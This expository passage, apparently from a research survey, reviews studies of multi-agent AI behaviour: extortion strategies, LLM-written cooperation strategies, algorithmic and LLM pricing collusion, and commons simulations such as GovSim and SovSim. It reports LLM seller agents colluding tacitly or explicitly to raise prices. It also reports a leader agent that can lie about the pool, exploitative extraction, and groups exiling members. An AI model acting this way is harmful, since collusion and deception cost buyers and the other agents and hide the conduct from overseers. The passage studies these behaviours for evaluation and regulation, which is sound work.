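Later work showed that extortion usually fails when strategies spread through a single population. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, explain that successful extortioners become common and then meet one another, and two extortioners earn only the payoff for mutual defection. In their simulations, evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations, of up to about ten. In larger populations, extortioners helped to displace defectors but were then replaced by more cooperative strategies. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, also found that extortionate strategies are not evolutionarily stable unless players can recognise their own kind and so avoid exploiting one another.

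Extortion can last between two separate populations because extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the organisms that live inside them, and also mention buyers and sellers, and rulers and subjects. If both sides adapted at the same speed, neither could extort the other. If one side adapted more slowly, it eventually took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation on average. The faster side did well briefly, then learned to give the slower side what it demanded. Biologists call this the Red King effect.

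A market of AI agents could have the same structure. If firms rarely change how their agents bargain, while couriers' agents adjust after every deal, the couriers' agents may learn to accept poor terms and the firms' agents may never learn to offer better ones. The couriers would then be worse off because their agents are better at learning. The remedy may be an agent that won't learn to accept terms below some minimum. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such "unbending" strategies can encourage fairness and cooperation.

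How operators reward agents also matters. The finding stated in the title of *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* suggests that marketplace operators should be wary of bonuses for beating the other side. All these results depend on which rivals a strategy meets. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across the full range of settings.

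### Strategies written by language models

Willis and colleagues tested what happens when people choose among AI agents and copy those that earn more. Three inexpensive models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) described strategies in plain language and then turned them into code. Half the prompts asked for a Collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half asked for a Selfish one, with words such as "opportunistic". The models produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.

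The three games were the public goods game, a game with a shared stock that regrows, and the collective risk game. In the collective risk game, every agent gets 2 if at least half the group contributes, and an agent that doesn't contribute keeps an extra 1 either way. Each game lasted twenty rounds.

The simulation had 512 users and worked as follows:

1. Each user has a model and an attitude, and plays with a strategy from the matching set. Users play four games each, in groups of four in one version of the experiment and groups of 64 in the other.
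2. Each user compares earnings with one other user and may copy that user's model and attitude. The chance is 50% if they earned the same, and rises to at most 73% if the other user earned more.
3. Occasionally a user's model or attitude changes at random.
4. Anyone whose model or attitude has changed draws a new strategy, and the next generation begins.

Willis and colleagues ran this 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations.

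| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The population settled into a lasting pattern in every case, but the pattern was good only in some of the small groups. The 23% for collective risk is no better than universal defection, which would score about 24% in a group of 64. Universal defection scores above zero because zero on that scale means that contributions fell just short of the threshold and went to waste.

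Group size matters partly because an agent loses more by contributing in a larger group. In the public goods game, each contributed unit is doubled and shared equally, so the contributor loses 0.5 units on net in a group of four but 0.97 in a group of 64. The total benefit to the group is the same in both cases.

Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users are Collective, on average one in sixteen groups of four will contain only Collective users. These groups earn a lot, and other users copy their members. An all-Collective group of 64 would almost never form by chance. Nearly every large group has a similar mix, and within each group the Selfish users tend to earn more, so imitation spreads selfishness. Willis and colleagues think this probably explains why small groups did better in the public goods and shared-stock games.

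A single agent also has less influence in a large group. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* identifies this as a main obstacle to cooperation among many players who make errors. When one agent stops contributing in response to a free rider, the others lose a noticeable amount in a group of four but hardly anything in a group of 64.

Asking for cooperation did not always produce high welfare. In groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's Collective strategies, welfare efficiency in the shared-stock game was only about 50%. But Gemini's Selfish strategies did fairly well in the public goods game even without any Collective ones, because they cooperated far more than the other models' Selfish strategies.

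The experiment leaves out much of what might protect a real society of agents. The strategies could react to earlier rounds, but nobody could rewrite one mid-game when it began to fail. Each agent saw only how many agents had cooperated in the previous round, so it couldn't reward, avoid or punish a particular agent. An agent could retaliate against one free rider in a group of 64 only by withholding its contribution from everyone. The agents also couldn't talk or make agreements.

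The users were also simple in that they cared only about their own earnings, had no brand loyalty and could switch at no cost. Willis and colleagues present the results as showing where imitation leads, and do not predict how fast a real population would get there. The numbers changed with how strongly earnings affected copying, but larger groups remained at greater risk of poor outcomes. The models were small and ran on a low reasoning setting, and stronger models might find better ways to cooperate or to exploit others.

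### When lasting and good go together

Small groups, long horizons, certain kinds of error and good records of past behaviour make a lasting arrangement more likely to be good. Each helps only under some conditions, and they affect one another.

The number of agents in a single interaction matters more than the size of the population. Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 users in both versions of their experiment and changed only how many played together. Hilbe and colleagues simulated agents that always played in pairs, and larger populations earned more on average. A marketplace with a million agents could therefore do well if most interactions involve two or three at a time, and a server shared by 64 agents could go badly even if no other agents exist.

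In theory, cooperation is possible in large groups too when agents expect many more rounds. The threat of permanent defection sustains contributions among four agents if the chance of another round is above one third, and among 64 agents if it is above about 49%. That is a modest requirement for agents on the same platform.

Errors make that threat impractical in large groups. If each agent defects by accident 1% of the time, a group of four will have its first accident after about 25 rounds on average, and a group of 64 after about two. That first accident would end cooperation for good. More forgiving strategies can restore cooperation, at least between two players. One such strategy, which did well in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. After an accidental defection, two players using it both defect once and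 then return to cooperation.

A long horizon can also protect a bad arrangement, since agents have more reason to obey a rule if they expect its enforcers to be around for years. Errors can help a population escape such an arrangement. In the pie game, higher error rates shortened the wait for equal sharing, because agents learned from occasional demands of 50 that compromise could work. An operator who removed every unpredictable action from a fractious market would keep it fractious permanently. The effect of deviations depends on who deviates and in which direction, as the example of the couriers and firms showed.

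Willis and colleagues suggest reputation as one way to support cooperation among agents, which were anonymous in their experiment. If agents could see who had contributed before, they could refuse to deal with free riders and keep cooperating with everyone else. But being able to recognise others also made classes possible in the pie game and let extortioners avoid extorting each other. Agents have a reason to behave well if others can see a record of what each one did, but a label that shows only an agent's maker or group lets others treat it worse however it behaves.

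## Who pays when pricing agents settle

When pricing programs compete, shoppers are outsiders, affected by the prices but not among the agents setting them. Markets are a good place to test how much it matters whether we count outsiders' welfare, because sellers' gains and buyers' losses can both be measured in money.

### Two sellers and eighteen buyers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them $2 a unit. Each day eighteen people consider buying one unit. Two of them would pay at most $3, two at most $4, and so on up to $11. The sellers set whole-dollar prices, and buyers go to the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, each seller gets half the buyers.

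The competitive price is what sellers charge in a one-round equilibrium. Here it is $3, because a seller that charged more would lose every buyer and one that charged $2 would make no profit. (Both charging $2 is also an equilibrium, but both sellers prefer $3.) The monopoly price, here $7, is what a single owner of both firms would charge to maximize their combined profit.

If both sellers charge $7, ten people buy and each seller makes $25 a day, compared with $9 at the competitive price. A seller could cut its price to $6, attract all twelve people willing to pay that much, and make $48 that day. But if its rival charged $3 from then on, the seller would make $9 on every later day instead of $25. Given that threat, a seller does better by keeping to $7 if the chance of another day is always above 23/39, or about 59%.

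Buyers' surplus in the table is the most each buyer would have paid minus what they did pay, added up over everyone who bought.

| Per day | Both charge $3 | Both charge $7 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each seller | $9 | $25 |
| Total profit | $18 | $50 |
| Gini of the sellers' profits | 0 | 0 |
| Buyers' surplus | $72 | $20 |
| Total profit plus buyers' surplus | $90 | $70 |

The $7 price has no drawbacks on measures that cover only the two sellers. It is stable, it produces the highest total profit the market allows, and the sellers share that profit equally. But the sellers gain $32 a day while the buyers lose $52. The ten people who still buy pay a total of $40 more. The other eight no longer buy, so they lose $12 in surplus and the sellers lose $8 in profit.

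The $7 price would be better overall only if a dollar for the sellers counted more than 1.625 times as much as a dollar for the buyers, which might be true if the buyers were rich and the sellers poor.

### The profit-gain index

Economists who test pricing programs usually report how far profits have risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

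If both sellers in the example charge $5, each makes $21, and the profit gain is (21 − 9)/(25 − 9), or 75%. So a price halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels gives the sellers three quarters of the extra profit.

An outcome with a low profit gain can still be bad for buyers. If both sellers charged $11, only two people would buy, and each seller would make $9, the same as at $3. The profit gain would be 0 at either price, but the buyers' surplus would be $72 at $3 and nothing at $11. An evaluator therefore needs to look at prices or buyers' surplus as well as the profit gain.

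### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each price in each situation. In the basic version, two sellers choose among fifteen prices, and a situation consists of the two prices from the previous period. There are 225 situations, so the table has 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates one of them:

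new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

The weight on future profit was 0.95, and the learning rate α was 0.15 in the main test. Each program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest estimated value. The products differ slightly, so a seller can charge a little more than its rival and still keep some customers. Nobody told the programs how demand worked or instructed them to collude.

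Over 1,000 sessions with two sellers, the average profit gain was 85%. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. They waited until the programs had settled, forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, and observed the other's response. In this market, a unit costs 1 to produce, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%. After a small forced cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period, which is hard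 to explain as a simple drift back to the old price.

The programs charged much less when punishment could not deter them. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the weight on future profit from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. The coarse list of prices alone could produce a gain of about 12%. Programs that could not remember past prices also made only modest gains.

An obvious objection is that the programs learned slowly. At one typical setting, they needed 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes, though they began raising prices well before that. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but what a program learns with one rival transfers poorly to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth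 of the original learning time.

The market was also very simple. Random swings in demand reduced the profit gain to 80% or 70%, depending on their size, and a rival that entered and left at random reduced it to below 60%. Calvano and colleagues mostly tested such complications one at a time, but a real market may have several at once.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without years of practice in a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the same market for 300 periods. In each period, each agent saw the cost of a unit, up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. The researchers told each agent to seek the highest long-run profit, but did not mention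 collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the rival was a program.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts in 21 runs each. In one, they told the agent to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both. With the first prompt, total profit was close to the monopoly level, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, their reported average profits imply a profit gain of about 55%. Agents with the first prompt also said, when asked, that undercutting sells more, so the difference wasn't due to knowledge.

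A seller would find it hard to predict such effects. In theory, an agent that cares less about the future is deterred less by retaliation, so it has more reason to undercut. Fish and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Yet the average price stayed at about 1.69, and the agents' notes became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Asking the model directly does not protect the seller either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no.

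To test whether worry about price wars raised prices, researchers rewound the runs to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The notes did affect prices, but the effect was small compared with the monopoly price, which is about 0.92 above cost.

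The evidence that the GPT-4 agents punish price cuts is weaker than for the Q-learning programs. After a rival cut its price by 10 cents, agents given the first prompt cut theirs by about 1 cent in the next period, and agents given the second prompt cut theirs by about 0.2 cents. The Q-learning programs responded to a 12-cent cut from 1.78 with a cut of about 24 cents. The GPT-4 estimates come from ordinary price movements, so a large, sudden cut might have drawn a stronger response. Still, they don't show that an agent would have lost money by undercutting, so the high prices may not have been an equilibrium.

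In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran the first prompt with a newer model, GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, and it behaved similarly. The average price was 1.79, and the profit gain works out to about 43%, lower than GPT-4's but well above the competitive level.

Companies that build these models have seen the same tendency. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

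Anthropic also removed all direct communication, and reports that the agents still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. This result is harder to interpret because sellers of identical goods would also match prices under perfect competition. The test of collusion is how far the price was above wholesale, which Anthropic doesn't report.

Agents can also avoid competing by selling different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to supply and divided up the market. If each firm sells only the product it makes most cheaply, production costs fall, but buyers of each product then have only one seller.

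### When the sellers use different models

Calvano and colleagues wondered whether different kinds of programs would find it harder to coordinate. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this with four sellers and four language models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Some markets used one model for all four sellers, some used two models for two sellers each, and the rest used all four models. Lee ran each of the eleven combinations twenty times, for 200 periods per run. The agents could not communicate and, as in the earlier experiments, nobody told them how demand worked.

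The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows averages over the last fifty periods. The changes in profit and surplus are relative to competition and are calculated from Lee's figures. They are in dollars per potential customer if a unit costs $1.

| Sellers' models | Profit gain | Average price | Change in total profit | Change in buyers' surplus | Runs that settled |
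|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 2.08 | +0.44 | −0.67 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude | 79% | 1.91 | +0.38 | −0.52 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | +0.35 | −0.78 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | +0.11 | −0.16 | 14 of 20 |
| All four models | 2% | 1.41 | +0.01 | −0.04 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT | −15% | 2.62 | −0.07 | −0.73 | 0 of 20 |

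Buyers lost more than sellers gained in every market where sellers gained anything. At the monopoly price, sellers would gain 0.48 and buyers would lose 0.66.

The profit-gain index can mislead. In the GPT market, the average price was well above the monopoly level, yet the index was below zero, which looks like fierce competition. The agents' notes contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near rivals' prices, and in most runs prices drifted to around 3. Sellers and buyers both ended up worse off than under competition. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where all the sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, though each was earning less than half its competitive profit.

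Whether a market settled was a poor guide to how well buyers did. The market with Gemini and Claude settled in every run and left buyers about as badly off as a monopoly would. The market with all four models settled in only a quarter of its runs, yet buyers kept almost all of their competitive surplus. But buyers did very badly in the GPT market, which never settled.

Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices typically fell for about thirty periods and then settled, and markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices. Sellers in a mixed market shared the gains unequally. When Gemini was paired with DeepSeek, it charged 1.85 on average while DeepSeek charged 1.79. The lower price attracted more customers, so DeepSeek's profit gain was 87% and Gemini's was 59%. The DeepSeek seller earned about 22% more money than the Gemini seller.

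In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. With all four models in one market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. Lee compares this pattern to price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and its followers charge slightly less and take its customers. The followers kept their advantage because the leader rarely responded. When newly undercut after the first thirty periods, Gemini cut its own price only 22% of the time and Claude only 18%.

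The earlier experiments produced unequal gains too. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different prompts, the one with the higher price made less profit. When Calvano and colleagues gave one seller lower costs, the other seller got a disproportionate share of the gain from collusion.

This inequality matters to the firms, but it shouldn't distract an evaluator from the buyers' losses. In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, the four sellers' average profits have a Gini coefficient of only about 0.05. Equalizing those profits would return nothing to the buyers, who lost 0.45 per potential customer.

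This also makes it harder for a regulator to decide which firm to hold responsible. Lee points out that the firm that led prices up gained relatively little, while the firm that gained most never raised its price.

Lee used the cheapest models from each company, with reasoning turned off or down, and a single prompt. The differences between mixed and single-model markets are also uncertain, since none of the seven holds up on Lee's main statistical test after correction for the number of comparisons. The experiment provides better evidence that models differ, and that mixing them doesn't reliably protect buyers, than it does about the effect of any particular mixture.

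### Petrol stations

Collusion is hard to detect in real markets because firms seldom disclose what pricing software they use. The best-known evidence comes from German petrol stations. According to Lee's summary, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations were each other's only local rivals, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not after only one did.

The finding suggests that the increase came from how the two programs responded to each other, because software that was simply better at predicting what drivers would pay should have benefited a single adopter too. It does not show how the programs responded, and since stations choose when to adopt software, something else might have changed at the same time.

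Evidence from other markets is similar but less specific. Lee cites research showing that all sellers' prices can rise when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology. Lee also cites work that found signs of tacit collusion in Amazon sellers' pricing patterns. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That alone isn't evidence of collusion, because the software might also reduce costs or identify customers who will pay more.

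None of this research isolates the effect of language models, although some firms now use them for pricing. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu (Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods) as recent adopters of generative AI pricing tools.

### High prices by mistake

Prices can also rise because pricing software uses a wrong model of demand. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) study a simple method that they say many firms use, in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*. The software estimates how sales depend on the firm's own price, ignores what rivals charge, and picks the price that should earn the most.

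Suppose each of two sellers has no costs, and its daily sales are

sales = 12 − 2 × own price + rival's price

The competitive price is $4, at which each seller makes $32. A seller that raises its price by $1 alone loses two sales, but if its rival happens to raise its price by $1 at the same time, it loses only one. Software that only has data from times when the two prices moved together, and doesn't use the rival's price, will estimate that sales are 12 minus the seller's own price. It will then charge $6, which is also the monopoly price, and each seller will make $36.

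No threat keeps the price at $6. Either seller could earn more, $40.50, by cutting its price to $4.50, so this is not an equilibrium of the one-round game. But each program sells six units at $6, exactly as its mistaken estimate predicts, so neither detects the more profitable price, and the pattern can last without being strategically stable.

Baek and colleagues prove that this kind of mistake can arise even if the sellers first try out prices independently. If their early prices are similar on average, and all above or all below the competitive price, the software tends to move them in the same direction. Each program's data then include the joint movements that lead to the mistake. Simulations based on the rental market around Boston, with varied apartments and tenants, also produced prices above the competitive level.

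However, firms might correct the mistake out of self-interest. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) compares sellers that ignore rivals' prices with sellers that include those prices in their estimates. Each seller earns more by switching to the second approach, and once all have switched, prices settle at the competitive level. Prices can also reach that level when all sellers ignore their rivals, provided they never stop experimenting, but the experiments cost them revenue.

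This is a good reason to doubt that prices based on a shared mistake will last where firms can easily see what their rivals charge. But Wu and Zeevi's better-informed sellers only try to maximise revenue in the next period, so the result doesn't apply to programs that plan ahead and retaliate, such as those in Calvano and colleagues' experiments.

A tenant pays the same whether the rent is too high by mistake or because of a threat, but the cause matters more to a regulator. Better estimates of demand should lower prices in the first case but could leave them high in the second. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between firms, and neither case involves one. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain pricing programs and test them in a simulated market. A regulator could then force one program to cut its price, as the researchers did. A program that punishes price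 cuts would respond in the next period, while one that ignores its rivals would adjust only as its own sales changed.

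## What goes wrong when lasting is the goal

Agents that share a lake can't keep their catch high the way two sellers can keep a price high while people keep buying, because the fish they take this month won't breed for the next. Overuse tends not to last when a resource can run out, so survival should be a better test of success in these settings than almost anywhere else. Researchers have often used it as the main score for groups of LLM agents.

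### GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, the fishing simulation behind the merged score that Shen and colleagues used, in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five LLM agents share a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month works as follows:

1. Every agent privately chooses how much to catch.
2. The catches become public, and the agents talk.
3. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the lake collapses and nobody catches anything again.

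A run ends after twelve months. A full lake can supply 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 tonnes for each of the five agents. Two other versions, one with a shared pasture and one with a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

The main measures are:

- **Survival:** how many months the stock lasts, and the share of runs in which it lasts all twelve.
- **Gain:** the total catch of each agent, which is 120 tonnes if everyone takes 10 a month.
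- **Efficiency:** the group's catch divided by 600 tonnes, up to a maximum of 1.
- **Equality:** 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' gains.
- **Over-use:** the share of individual catches above the sustainable level.

The agents ran on fifteen models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full year in 53% of runs, with an average gain of 66 tonnes. With most of the smaller models, the resource collapsed within a month or two. Claude 3 Haiku's agents never kept it going past the first month but still scored 91% for equality, because they had divided the last of it fairly evenly.

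Piatti and colleagues blamed most failures on the agents' inability to foresee the long-term effects of their actions. Letting the agents talk helped, and so did adding a sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) confirmed the main pattern in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, using the lake version and three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both lasted twelve months in every run, with almost perfect equality, but GPT-4-turbo's agents caught 120 tonnes each while GPT-4o's caught only 71.

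With the added sentence in the prompt, GPT-4o's gain rose to 116 tonnes. An evaluator who looked only at survival would have concluded that the sentence did nothing for GPT-4o, because its agents already lasted the full year without it.

Lasting is still difficult for later models. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where each agent needs seven units of fish a round. Even with plenty of fish, at least one agent was still active after twelve rounds in only 72.5% of runs.

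Making a resource last longer did not always increase a group's total gain in *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which used the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and took away the agents' ability to talk. On average, the stock lasted 27% of the twelve months with a standard prompt and 85% with a prompt that had each agent work out a division of labour from the situation they could all see. In the pasture version, the grass lasted 72% of the year with this second prompt and 50% with a rival prompt, but the groups' total gains were almost the same, at 254 and 257.

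### Three ways to keep a lake

Suppose five agents start with a full lake and fish it in the same way every month for a year.

| Monthly catch | Does the lake last? | Total catch | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes anything | Yes | 0 | undefined |
| Each agent takes 10 tonnes | Yes | 600 | 0 |
| One agent takes 46 and four take 1 each | Yes | 600 | 0.72 |

The Gini is undefined in the first row because its formula divides by the average catch, which is 0. In the last row it is close to 0.8, the maximum for five agents. Rewarding a system only for survival does not favor any of these outcomes over the others.

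GovSim's efficiency measure identifies the waste in the first row, and its equality measure identifies the unequal split in the last. Its over-use measure is less helpful. The printed formula compares one agent's catch with the limit for the whole group, so a catch of 46 tonnes would not count as over-use. Curvo and colleagues report 100% over-use for agents that took 20 tonnes each, so the software evidently compares each catch with an equal share of the limit. By that test, over-use in the last row is 20%, the same as if one agent took 11 tonnes and the others a little under 10.

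Once the lake is even slightly unpredictable, a system that seeks only survival is no longer indifferent and prefers the first row, which is worse for every agent than either of the others. If there is a 2% chance each month that the fish fail to breed, a group that takes 50 tonnes every month regardless will empty the lake after one bad month, because only 50 tonnes will be left. Its chance of getting through the year is 0.98<sup>11</sup>, or about 80%, and its average catch over the year is 548 tonnes. The system would give up that entire catch to raise the chance of survival to 100% by never fishing.

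Real groups of LLM agents also differ in what they get out of surviving. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added leaders to GovSim, along with random regrowth and a limit of six cycles. Groups of twenty GPT-4.1 agents survived every run under two set-ups. In one, the agents elected leaders from mostly self-interested candidates and caught 207 units in total, with an equality score of 0.80. In the other, a single leader who cared about the group stayed in charge, and the agents caught 173 units, with an equality score of 0.95. Multiplying catch by equality, as Sen's index does, gives about 166 and 164, so even someone who values both might find it hard to choose.

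In another of their set-ups, making the lake last longer added little to the catch. When the candidates were mostly altruistic, the lake lasted five of the six cycles on average, and the group caught 117 units. Groups with no leader emptied the lake in the first cycle and caught 100 units.

### Whose survival?

In GovSim, survival means the stock lasts. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Each of their agents eats a fixed amount every round, and a run ends as soon as the stock collapses or any agent starves.

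Under this definition, a group can fail by taking too little. In simulations with simple rule-following agents, altruistic groups lasted longer than selfish ones when the fish grew back slowly. When the fish grew back quickly, selfish groups lasted longer, because some altruists caught too little to live on. Altruistic groups of smaller language models also sometimes starved when fish were plentiful. GovSim's definition would count a group that starved as having survived if the lake was still healthy.

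Gupta and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often lasted the full fifty rounds when fish were plentiful. It kept adjusting its targets and cautiously raised them late in the run. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 adopted more conservative rules early and lasted about thirty rounds.

If Rehm's requirement of seven units a round were applied to the lake example, only the equal split would pass of the three patterns. Taking nothing would starve all five agents, and the 46-tonne pattern would starve four. But the requirement would also allow exploitation, such as one agent taking 22 tonnes while the other four took 7 each (a Gini of 0.24), and waste, such as all five taking exactly 7 and leaving 180 tonnes a year uncaught.

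Ending the run at the first death treats losing one agent the same as losing all of them, so a group gets no credit for keeping the others alive.

Rehm's main measure counts a run as a success if it lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves. Agents can vote to exile members, and exile doesn't count as a failure. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a round to five agents that need 35. Groups that could write their own laws succeeded in 2.5% of runs. Either more time to reason or a shared reserve of 100 units raised this to 27.5%. All eleven successful groups with more reasoning time had removed members, while ten of the eleven with the reserve still had all five.

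The reserve of 100 units was large enough in principle. If the agents keep the lake healthy, the shortfall is at most 7 units a round, which the reserve would cover for fourteen rounds. But the agents had to pass a law to share it out, and most groups failed anyway.

Agreement to an exile is also weak evidence that it was acceptable. In a test with a single fixed law, Rehm varied one sentence of the prompt. When the lake could not feed everyone, agents voted for their own removal 91% of the time when reminded of their duty to the community and 2.5% of the time when instructed to act in their own interest. An operator who wants a group to last could therefore use the prompt to get members to volunteer to leave.

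### Bosses and kings

People who trust persistence can reasonably reply to the example of the 46-tonne agent that an agent able to take so much will usually take more, and then the lake won't last. Piatti and colleagues found some evidence for this when they added a selfish newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had been fishing together for three months. The share of runs that lasted a year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain nearly halved.

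Borah (2026) tested unequal power more directly in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, with a simulation called SovSim. Four agents share a pool of $120 for twelve rounds. Whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In the symmetric game, each agent can take up to $30 a round. In the other games, one agent moves last, after seeing what the rest took. This agent is either a boss, who has the same $30 limit as everyone else, or a king, who can take everything left. In the harshest game, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand and can lie about it.

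The table shows how far the share of runs lasting all twelve rounds fell, compared with the symmetric game.

| Game | Average fall, six main models | Average fall, all eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | 53% | 35% |
| King | 77% | 73% |
| King who can lie | 87% | 87% |

Across the eleven models, pools collapsed sooner when the leader took a larger share, with a correlation of −0.86. Exploitation usually destroyed the pool, so a pool that lasted was some evidence that its leader had shown restraint.

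Ignorance doesn't explain the collapses well. GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount in all fifty of Borah's test questions, but as king it took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed in the first round.

A group can survive even while its boss exploits the workers. GPT-5's groups survived all five boss games, although the boss took an average of 37% of what the workers left each round. Borah's averages almost exactly match a pattern in which the boss takes the full $30 and each worker takes $9 for eleven rounds, then everyone takes $30 in the last round. In this pattern, the boss takes more than half of what the group extracts in each of the first eleven rounds.

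How badly the workers fared depends on the payoff formula:

payoff per round = own extraction / 3 + money left in the pool / 4

Under that pattern, the boss ends with about 293 points and each worker with 216. In the symmetric game, GPT-5's agents averaged 231 each. If that is the right comparison, the boss gained by leaving the workers with less than they would otherwise have had, though only about 6% less. Everyone receives an equal payout from the money left in the pool, which reduced the inequality.

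The $30 limit seems to have kept these pools from running out, since GPT-5's groups lasted less than four rounds on average when the leader was a king. In this pattern the agents also empty the pool in the last round, which Borah evidently still counts as survival. So lasting twelve rounds doesn't show that anything would have been left for a thirteenth.

### Efficient at what?

Borah took the efficiency measure from GovSim, where an agent's payoff is its catch. In SovSim, the payoff also depends on the agent's share of the pool. If an agent takes $3, it gains 1 point from the money and loses 0.75 from its share of the pool, for a net gain of 0.25. Each of the other three agents loses 0.75, so the group loses 2 points overall. Efficiency still rises, because it measures extraction as a share of the $720 that the group could sustainably take in twelve rounds.

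| Symmetric game | Efficiency | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 925 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 1,052 |
| Nobody takes anything | 0 | 1,440 |

GPT-4o's agents took less than GPT-5's and were better off, so ranking the models by efficiency reverses their order on welfare. In SovSim, taking nothing gives agents the highest possible payoff because an untouched pool gives its members a return every round. The same choice is the worst way to use the lake, which provides nothing unless agents take from it. An evaluator has to know whether agents benefit from the stock they leave untouched before calling restraint wasteful.

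### Selection for persistence

In these experiments, researchers chose survival as a score. But selection can favour lasting even when nobody chooses it, because whatever fails to last or spread disappears. Farming is a plausible historical example. It could feed more people on the same land than foraging, so it could spread even where farmers worked harder and ate worse than foragers.

Bostrom (2004) suggests in *The future of human evolution* that evolution might go on producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that we care about. Music, play and friendship use time and resources, so beings that don't bother with them might outcompete those that do.

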